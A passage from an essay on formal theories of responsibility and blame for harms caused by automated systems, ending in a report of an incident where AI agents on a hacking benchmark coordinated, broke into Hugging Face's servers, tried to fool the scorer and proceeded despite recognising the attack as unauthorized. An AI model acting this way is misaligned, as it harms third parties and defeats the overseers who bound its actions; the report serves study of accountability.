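The test also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a health-care program that must choose one of three treatments for a patient who has a 60 per cent chance of dying without treatment. The treatments reduce the risk to 55, 30 or 10 per cent. None guarantees survival, so under the usual test the program is not responsible for the patient's death even if it picks the least effective one.

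Under one proposed definition, an agent is responsible for the *risk* if it knew how to lower it. This works for the treatments but is too strict for a self-driving car, which can nearly always reduce its risk to zero by parking. Under another definition, an agent is responsible only for raising the risk above its starting level.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Failed to minimise the risk? | Increased the risk? |
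| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst treatment | 55% | Yes | No |
| Middle treatment | 30% | Yes | No |
| Best treatment | 10% | No | No |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | Yes | No |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| Car stops | 0% | No | No |

Under the second definition, the program that chose a 55 per cent risk of death over a 10 per cent one is not to blame, because doing nothing would have been slightly worse. A third definition, from earlier work, sets a limit that the risk must not exceed, but someone has to choose the limit. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions and regard their logic, which can express all three, as their main contribution. Choosing between the definitions requires a norm about how much risk is acceptable, so this account still needs some duties.

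Under all three definitions, an agent can be responsible even if no harm results, so two firms that skipped the same safety test would be equally responsible even if only one happened to cause harm. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) likewise argues that making harm more probable is a ground for responsibility separate from causing it.

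### Frankfurt's objection

The idea behind this account has an obvious appeal, since people often defend themselves by saying "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice" (*Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). Jiang and Naumov attribute the idea to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt did state the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, but he stated it in order to reject it.

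In Frankfurt's main counterexample, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to do it, for example by hypnosis or interfering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt thinks that coercion excuses people only when they act *because* of it.

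One reply is that Jones did have a slight alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black's plan relies on some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch, and Jones could have given a different sign. But that alternative seems too trivial to make someone responsible. More importantly for the formal account, a different sign would not have prevented the outcome.

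Suppose a supervisor deliberately steers a robot into a worker, and a hidden program would have done the same if the supervisor had steered away. Nothing the supervisor could have done would have saved the worker, so under the definition the supervisor is not to blame. That is clearly wrong if the aim is to assign moral blame. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a case they credit to Frankfurt, in which someone under the influence of medication shoots a person, and conclude that the shooter is not responsible. But Frankfurt could agree, because the medication actually caused the shooting. The difficult case is one like the supervisor's, where the interference never happens.

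The principle also uses "only if", so even if it were true, the ability to do otherwise would be necessary for blame but not sufficient. The formal definition treats the power to prevent a harm as sufficient, which is why Naumov's uncle meets it. The definition is more useful for finding out who had control, so that designers can give that control to someone suitable, than for deciding who deserves blame.

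### A different gap from Matthias's

Jiang and Naumov say that writers use "responsibility gap" with essentially the same meaning in many contexts. Naumov and Tao more carefully separate two senses. In one, which they associate with Matthias, the agent who would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as animals and many AI systems do. In the other, the way a group makes decisions leaves no single agent responsible. The clemency gap is of the second kind. It involves only humans, who know exactly what each decision will do.

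Changing the rules can close a gap of this kind while leaving Matthias's open. If a robot alone decides whether to brake, then under the formal definition it is responsible whenever it fails to brake and hurts someone, so there is no formal gap. But anyone who doubts that robots can deserve blame will still want to know which human, if any, is to blame. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, but their definition does not explain why.

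Treating the manufacturer's decision to sell the robot as the first move would make even the most careful manufacturer responsible for every injury, as with Ramírez Abarca's passive responsibility.

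## Blame as a matter of degree

The preventability test is all or nothing. If ten factories pollute a river at the same time, and any two would have killed the fish, none of them is to blame under this test, because no factory could have prevented the deaths alone. That seems wrong, but so does blaming each factory as much as if it had killed the fish by itself. Some computer scientists therefore start from a theory of causation and measure responsibility and blame on a scale from 0 to 1.

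### Two children and a bottle

Courts often use the "but-for" test, under which an act causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer in a well-known example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy, who never miss, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown.

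Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains a definition of causation, developed with Judea Pearl, that handles this case. It uses a structural causal model, which is a list of variables together with equations for how some of them depend on others. Here each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- ST and BT stand for Suzy's throw and Billy's throw. Factors outside the model determine both.
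- SH, "Suzy's rock hits", is 1 if ST is 1.
- BH, "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle", is 1 if BT is 1 and SH is 0.
- BS, "the bottle shatters", is 1 if SH or BH is 1.

To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we set ST to 0 and leave the other equations alone. BH becomes 1, so the bottle still shatters.

Under the definition, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome depends on the act in some contingency, a situation in which we set certain other variables to chosen values. Suzy's throw is a cause because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown.

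A further condition keeps Billy's throw from qualifying as a cause. If the act still happens in the contingency, the outcome must occur too, even if we reset events between the act and the outcome to what they actually were. For Billy, the contingency is that Suzy does not throw. His rock did not actually hit the intact bottle, so we reset BH to 0. Neither rock then hits and the bottle survives, so his throw is not a cause.

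The verdict depends on the model. If we leave out SH and BH, nothing distinguishes the two children, and both throws are causes. Halpern thinks this is an advantage, because people who disagree about causes often disagree about how to describe what happened. If two people shot at a victim, for example, evidence about which side the fatal bullet entered from distinguishes the shooters in the same way that SH and BH distinguish the children.

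### How far an act was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses this definition to measure an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 0 if the act was not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five of the other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one vote for the winner became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. Each of the ten factories has degree 1/9, because eight of the others would have to stop polluting before that factory became decisive.

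These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. In the close election, for instance, the six voters' degrees add up to 6. The measure also does not depend on how many others were equally decisive, so a lone voter who wins an election 1–0 has the same degree as each winning voter in a 100–99 result. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

They also discuss a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a mistake. The porch would have held if either had stayed away, so by their definition both have degree 1. They suggest giving heavier loads more weight in the formula, but both people would still get the same degree, because no other variable has to change for either person's action to make the difference.

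Suzy's degree depends on which contingencies we allow. If we have to imagine that Billy did not throw, that is one change and her degree is 1/2. We could instead hold BH at its actual value of 0 while Billy throws, which takes no changes and makes her degree 1. But then Billy, who never misses, would have to miss an intact bottle. If we rule out such far-fetched contingencies, her degree is again 1/2.

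If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time and either would have been enough to break it, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. American tort law often works differently. A wrongdoer's legal responsibility does not normally shrink because someone else also caused the injury. If the bottle is worth $100 and Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the whole $100 from Suzy.

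### What the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that accounts for uncertainty. For each situation the agent considers possible before acting, we multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, and add up the results.

Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills someone may even have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

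The degree of blame depends on whether we use beliefs from before or after the harm. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will fall ill, the spraying costs him an expected $30. Once he has a cold, the chance that he would have stayed well without the insecticide is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

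### What the agent could have done instead

Neither of these measures looks at what else the agent could have done, or how hard it would have been. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both. If the agent did a and could have done b, the blameworthiness of a for a harm, relative to b, is

(P(harm if a) − P(harm if b)) × (N − (cost of b − cost of a)) / N

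If either difference is negative, it counts as 0. N is larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger N is, the less an act's cost reduces blame. To get the agent's overall blameworthiness, we calculate the formula for every alternative and take the highest result.

In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does not pull a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth person's chance of death falls to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has no blameworthiness for the five deaths, since pulling the lever would not have made them less likely. For the sixth death, the difference in probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever costs nothing, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8. If pulling it costs 10 and N is 100, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 90/100 = 0.72.

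The second factor handles cases such as Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference in probability is 1, but we would not normally blame Bob for staying alive. If we set N only slightly above the cost of Bob's life, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

This approach gives a sensible result for the health-care program that chose a treatment with a 55 per cent risk of death over one with a 10 per cent risk. If the treatments cost the same, the program's blameworthiness is 0.45. A self-driving car that could have cut a 0.001 per cent risk to zero by parking has almost no blameworthiness.

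The formula uses only what the agent could expect beforehand, so the degree of blame is the same whether or not the harm happens. It also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. They do not settle how to combine intention with the degree of blame.

That omission matters in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Frankfurt's case. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones has never heard of Black, he is highly blameworthy, which is a better result than the preventability test gives. But if Jones was certain that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness is 0. They find this reasonable, but a poisoner does not seem less guilty for knowing that the victim would have died anyway. They can at least say that Jones intended the death.

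### A hundred fishermen

Everyone in a crowd could use Jones's excuse. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, so each decides he may as well do the same, and the fish die. No fisherman thought his own choice would make much difference to the risk, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. We can hardly call their beliefs unreasonable, since they turned out to be true.

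To deal with this, Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how much to blame the group. They compare the probability that the fish would die as things stood with the probability if the fishermen had coordinated, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for a legal limit on catches. The group's blameworthiness is the amount by which it could have lowered that probability, reduced for the cost of coordinating in the same way as before. It depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated and at what cost, not on whether they wanted to. If no two of them spoke the same language, the group would bear little blame.

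They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Suppose two factories pollute a river, and the fish have a 90 per cent chance of dying. A filter at factory A alone would cut this to 70 per cent, one at factory B alone to 50 per cent, and filters at both to 10 per cent. If filters cost almost nothing, the blame is 0.2 for A alone, 0.4 for B alone and 0.8 for the pair. To divide the 0.8, we add the factories one at a time, in each possible order, and average the blame each one adds.

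| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 0.8. Friedenberg and Halpern base their argument for this method on three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, and renaming the members must make no difference. Also, if a member adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, that member's share must be at least as large in the first case as in the second. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements.

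The degree of blame depends on beliefs, as in the example of a seven-member committee voting on a bill. The bill needs four votes to pass, but five members vote no and it fails. Any n members could have put pressure on the committee at a cost of 100 each, which would have raised every member's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Switching one's own vote has a further cost. Each row of the table covers one member and uses that member's beliefs.

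| Member's vote and beliefs | Group's blame | Member's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No; others 60% likely to vote yes; switching costs 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| No; as in the first row, but switching costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| No; as in the first row, but pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| No; as in the first row, but others 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Yes; same beliefs as in the first row | 0.157 | 0.022 |

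The member who voted yes still gets a little blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. The group's blame is lower in the third row than in the first, but the member's share is slightly higher, because her own vote matters more when pressure works less well. The shares of all seven members add up to the group's blame only if we calculate them from a single set of beliefs. If we judge each member by her own beliefs, some of the blame may be left out or counted twice.

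If the fishermen are all alike, this method gives each of them a hundredth of the group's blame, which is at most 0.01. Each is still nearly blameless, but the small shares now add up to something. Whether that is enough depends on whether blame can be divided among people. Kiener thinks that each contributor is answerable for the whole harm. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compares some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour no single ingredient accounts for. Neither Kiener nor Cooper would want the shares to add up to the group's blame.

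### More blame for doing better

Friedenberg and Halpern let each agent act only once, but robots that work together make decisions over and over. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that share a single score. The blame to be divided is the difference between the best score the team could have expected and the one its behaviour leads to. They prove that no method can do all of the following:

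- divide up exactly the whole loss
- give equal blame to agents who contributed equally to the loss
- give no blame to an agent who could not have improved the score, alone or as part of any group
- never give an agent more blame for behaving in a way that gets the team an equal or better score

The example in their proof has two agents, who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team scores 0 if both choose 0, and 0.9 if either chooses 1. Otherwise it scores 2.

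Suppose both agents choose 0, so the team loses 2. The agents are in the same position, so each must get a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the team scores 0.9 and loses only 1.1. The score is 0.9 whatever the second agent chooses, so the second agent's blame is 0 and the first agent gets all 1.1. The first agent's blame has gone up from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's score.

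The Shapley value meets the first three conditions, so it must break the fourth. Triantafyllou and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation in which one agent steered across a grid and another could override it at a penalty. The second agent used a model of the first's behavior to decide when to step in. Under the Shapley value, it could have reduced its blame by acting on a false model instead of the correct one.

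Another method blames each agent for whatever it could have gained by changing its own behaviour alone. This never penalises an agent for doing better, but in a simulation with four agents, the total blame exceeded the loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and was zero when two had to change together. The Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every group the same weight, assigned too much blame when two agents had to change together.

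Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each group, it divides what the group could have gained equally among the members who can make a difference to some group, and it averages the results over all groups. In the two-agent example, the first agent's blame falls, as it should, from 1 to about 0.73 when that agent does better, but a third of the loss is assigned to no one. An agent that does better may not get less blame, however, if its change in behaviour affects which agents can make a difference. If the score for choosing 1 were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first agent's blame would rise to about 1.27.

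Investigators also rarely know exactly how each agent behaves. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour, the Shapley value typically gave an agent too much blame. They therefore suggest giving each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

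The drawback is that agents get too little blame, and the shortfall grows with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that this can encourage bad behaviour, because agents face smaller penalties for it. The danger seems greatest when the party facing blame also keeps the records. A firm that logged little of what its robots did would make their behaviour harder to estimate, and so reduce their blame.

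### Where the norms come in

These calculations depend on numbers that someone has to choose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a driver who has had several beers and runs over a pedestrian. If the driver sincerely believed that an accident was unlikely, using that belief would make the blame low, so they think we should use the probabilities the driver ought to have had. Likewise, we should judge a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings by what the warnings said. The formula works with either the beliefs people had or the ones they ought to have had, so we need a separate standard for what people ought to know.

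We also have to decide which costs should reduce blame. In the committee, the member who would have lost 2,000 by switching her vote gets less blame than the one who would have lost 500. That seems fair if the cost is angering the voters she represents, but not if it is losing a bribe. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the costs to come from the agent or from society. If a firm can count its lost profits in full, then the more money it makes from a dangerous machine, the less blame it gets for not switching it off.

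The choice of N can matter just as much, and the formula does not determine it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say only that N must exceed the cost of every available act and that it will depend on the situation. If pulling the lever costs 10, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of about 0.07 when N is 11 and 0.79 when N is 1,000.

Norms can affect causation too, especially when the harm comes from an omission. Suppose Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors and none of them treats him. Any of them could have, so if the model includes them all, each doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's continued illness. Halpern describes a refinement, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only those at least as normal as what happened. Billy's assigned doctor would normally treat him and the other doctors would not,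 so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

What counts as normal depends partly on what usually happens and partly on morality, convention and law. A seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash may count as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the crash was unusually violent. Halpern admits that this gives whoever builds the model a lot of freedom, since a suitable normality ranking can stop any act from counting as a cause.

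Even so, breaking a rule does not in itself add to an agent's blame under any of these formulas. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a crash at a junction, where one driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided it by speeding. If only outcomes matter, the law-abiding driver deserves more of the blame. They accept that a duty-based approach would put more of the blame on the driver who ignored the sign, and they mean their methods to complement such an approach, not replace it.

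## One accident under the four formal definitions

Invented numbers for the warehouse accident make the formal definitions easier to compare. Suppose a robot that meets a crouching worker misreads the worker with probability 0.10 if the maker skipped the test and 0.02 if the maker ran it. When the robot misreads a worker, a supervisor who is watching stops it nine times in ten. These figures give four possible risks of injury.

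| | Supervisor watches | Supervisor does not watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot tested | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Robot untested | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.10 |

On the day of the accident, the maker had skipped the test and the supervisor was not watching, so the risk was 0.10. The firm had put a supervisor on duty. Assume that binding rules required the maker to test, the firm to staff the post and the supervisor to watch. Assume also that the maker expected the supervisor to watch 95 per cent of the time, that the supervisor knew the robot was untested, and that costs don't count.

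| Definition | Steps | Maker | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of a norm | Each had a duty and did not perform it | To blame | To blame |
| Stit logic | No choice by either rules out every history with an injury, and none makes an injury certain | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Power to prevent | Testing alone leaves a risk of 0.02, and watching alone leaves 0.01 | Not responsible | Not responsible |
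| Degree of blame, own beliefs | Maker: a misreading gets past the supervisor with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, and (0.10 − 0.02) × 0.145 = 0.0116. Supervisor: 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.0116 | 0.09 |
| Shapley share of the group's blame | Group: 0.10 − 0.002 = 0.098. Maker: average of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 and 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. Supervisor: average of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 and 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.054 |

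The firm gets no blame under any definition, because it followed the rules and had no better action available in the model. The degrees measure how much risk a party could have removed, so a degree of 0.09 does not mean that the party bears 9 per cent of the guilt or owes that share of the damages.

### Guarantees and probabilities

Under stit logic and the preventability test, no one is responsible, because no choice makes the worker completely safe. The preventability test had the same problem with the three medical treatments. The supervisor would still not be responsible if the stop button worked 999,999 times in a million, but would be solely responsible if it never failed. Such a small difference in the button's reliability should not decide whether a person is to blame.

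*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) uses the weaker criterion from the clemency case, which holds everyone else's actions fixed. Its model has no chance events, so to apply it here we also have to hold the day's chance events fixed. In the accident as first described, either the test or a watching supervisor would have saved the worker, so the supervisor and whoever skipped the test are both responsible.

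If we knew only the probabilities, we could say that watching would have saved the worker with probability 0.9, and testing with probability 0.8, provided that testing never causes new misreadings.

Parker and colleagues also consider a stricter condition that allows excuses. An accusation succeeds only if the alternative action would never have turned out worse by the values in the model. Skipping the test is cheaper on a day when nobody crouches in an aisle. As with Ramírez Abarca's dominance rule, the maker is therefore excused if saving money is one of those values, even if it ranks below safety. The supervisor could make the same excuse if reading the news counted as a benefit.

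### Whose beliefs count

The maker's score of 0.0116 is low because the maker expected someone else to catch its mistakes. If it had known that nobody would be watching, its score would have been 0.08, nearly seven times as high.

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, object to discounts of this kind. They accept probabilities for natural events but not, in general, for what other people will do, because people could use such probabilities to evade responsibility they deserve. For example, a soldier in a firing squad could plead that the others were almost certain to shoot. Without a probability that the supervisor watches, we know only that skipping the test added between 0.008 and 0.08 to the risk, and someone would still have to choose a figure in that range.

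Ignoring expectations seems too strict, since people who work together have to rely on one another. But the maker's reliance on the supervisor seems reasonable only if the maker told the firm that the robots were untested and needed constant watching. Even then, 95 per cent may not have been a sensible estimate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to use the beliefs a party ought to have had, and a maker of automated machines ought to know that people watch them less carefully over time.

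If the maker had thought the supervisor equally likely to watch or not, its score would have been 0.08 × 0.55 = 0.044, the same as its Shapley share. The two match because, with two parties, the Shapley value averages what each could have achieved if the other had behaved well and if the other had behaved badly. It gives these two cases equal weight, whatever anyone actually expected.

### Which alternatives count

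So far, the firm's only choice has been whether to staff the post. It could also have decided not to run the robots, which would have made the worker completely safe. If we add that option, only the firm is responsible under the preventability test, although it broke no rule. The firm's degree of blame is only 0.02 × 0.145 = 0.0029 if it shared the maker's view of the supervisor and thought the robots had passed their test.

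A less drastic option also changes the Shapley shares. Suppose the firm could have fitted sensors that halved the risk whatever the others did. The best achievable risk is now 0.001, so the group's blame is 0.099. Averaging over the six orders in which we can add the three parties gives the maker 0.036, the supervisor 0.0435 and the firm 0.0195. The firm now has about a fifth of the blame for the same accident because we have listed another action it could have taken.

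The robot may belong on the list too. If we count driving on as the robot's choice rather than as chance, only the robot meets the preventability test, because it could have stood still.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others. If the change is to the machinery, both the maker and the supervisor know about it. The last two columns list the maker's figure first. The preventability column also gives the results for passive causal responsibility in stit logic.

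| Change | Breach of a norm | Power to prevent | Own beliefs | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both | No one | 0.0116 and 0.09 | 0.044 and 0.054 |
| The stop button always works | Both | Supervisor | 0.004 and 0.10 | 0.04 and 0.06 |
| A tested robot never misreads anyone | Both | Maker | 0.0145 and 0.09 | 0.055 and 0.045 |
| The maker expects the supervisor to watch half the time | Both | No one | 0.044 and 0.09 | 0.044 and 0.054 |
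| The supervisor thinks the robot passed its test | Both | No one | 0.0116 and 0.018 | 0.044 and 0.054 |
| No rule requires the test | Supervisor | No one | 0.0116 and 0.09 | 0.044 and 0.054 |

If the button and the test were both perfect, either party could have guaranteed safety, and the preventability test would hold both responsible.

Breach depends only on what the rules are and who kept them, so better equipment makes no difference. But the form of the rules can matter as much as their content. The table assumes the maker and the supervisor each have a separate contract with the firm. Kharraz and colleagues assign blame to the earliest cause of a violation. If a single contract instead required the maker to test and then the supervisor to watch, the maker would break it before the supervisor's shift began and would be the only one to blame.

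The Shapley shares depend on how much each party could have reduced the risk. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a formula that gives the same two shares for the warehouse. The formula keeps some parties' actual conduct fixed and measures how far everyone else could have lowered the risk.

Their own example has two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. The car with the better chance of stopping gets a 0.64 share of responsibility, and the other gets 0.24. Neither is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked. In the warehouse, the supervisor gets a larger share because watching removes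 90% of the risk, while testing removes 80%.

### The last human in the chain

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a tendency to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

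At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from another reading that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. Later accounts gave more weight to the design of the control room and to managers who had ignored a recurring blockage.

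The formal definitions give different results for these operators. Leaving the pumps on would probably have prevented the meltdown, so a definition based only on what they could have done counts against them. Their degree of blame, calculated from their own beliefs, would be close to zero, because they thought they were making the plant safer. But judging operators by their own beliefs does not always result in low blame. In the warehouse case, the supervisor's degree of blame on this measure is nearly eight times the maker's, because the maker counted on the supervisor and the supervisor knew that the maker had skipped the test.

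The preventability test shares this tendency, most clearly when the supervisor, who acts last, has a perfect stop button. The supervisor would then be solely responsible, even if the maker had sold a robot that misread every worker. A maker could therefore move all the responsibility onto the supervisor by making the button perfect. The Shapley value has a milder form of the same problem, since a perfect button raises the supervisor's share from 0.054 to 0.06.

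Some of this blame may be fair, because a person with a reliable way to prevent an injury should use it. But the calculation assumes that the supervisor could have watched for the whole shift. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less alert as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Suppose that even a supervisor who tried hard would pay attention only half the time. The lowest risk the supervisor could have achieved alone is then 0.055. The supervisor's Shapley share falls to 0.027 and the maker's rises to 0.062.

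The gap between apparent and real control can be even wider if the stop button was broken, nobody knew, and only the skipped test would have revealed it. Watching would then not have helped the worker, so the supervisor's Shapley share drops to 0.009 and the maker's rises to 0.089. But the supervisor still scores 0.09 when judged by their own beliefs, and is still in breach of the duty to watch. It may be fair to criticize them for ignoring a danger they thought they could prevent, but neither result means they could have saved the worker.

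A definition based on breach can also put blame on the operator if the rules give only the operator a relevant duty. In aviation, according to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model. But the autopilot had met its standard, so under these rules only the pilots could have breached a duty.

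Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known. In 2018, by contrast, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking.

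Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and does not show how often courts make the same mistake.

### What the rules must settle first

A normative system has to specify the parties, the options open to each and the duties that bind them before anyone can run these calculations. For the numerical definitions, it must also specify whose beliefs and costs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what the beliefs of a group would be. One could use society's view of what a reasonable person would believe, or one member's view, but the choice has to be explicit.

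The system also needs rules of evidence. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, which is hard to get when some of the agents are people. In the warehouse, an investigator would need to know what the supervisor would have done if the robot had turned a minute earlier or the telephone had rung.

The 0.10 may be the hardest number to establish, because the maker skipped the test that was supposed to measure how often the robot misreads people. Suppose the surviving evidence fits any rate from 0.04 to 0.10. The maker's Shapley share is 0.044 at a rate of 0.10 and 0.011 at a rate of 0.04. Under Triantafyllou and colleagues' principle of giving each party the least blame consistent with the evidence, the maker's share would be 0.011, so the maker would benefit from not having run the test. A rule could instead presume the higher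 rate whenever the party that should have measured it did not, unless that party can show that the true rate was lower.

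## Whether people could foresee, control and trace the harm

After a real accident, someone has to find out the facts we could decide for ourselves in the warehouse example, such as how often the robot misread people and how well the stop button worked. The philosophical dispute also depends on such facts. Matthias holds that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does if nobody could predict or control it, while his critics reply that people can be to blame for taking the risk. To choose between them in a particular case, we need to know what kind of harm people could foresee, whether anyone could have stopped it, and whether the records show who did what.

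### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, so that the tests would show the models' full abilities.

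The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The report estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

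According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. (Words like "believed" describe what the agents wrote and did, not any inner experience.) OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

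Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They then gained full control of part of OpenAI's internal systems.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking real systems, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

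Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, writes that the law would be clear if a person had broken in, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent does. Since a human hacker would have been responsible, Himmelreich's test implies a responsibility gap unless we can find a person or company to blame for what the agents did.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

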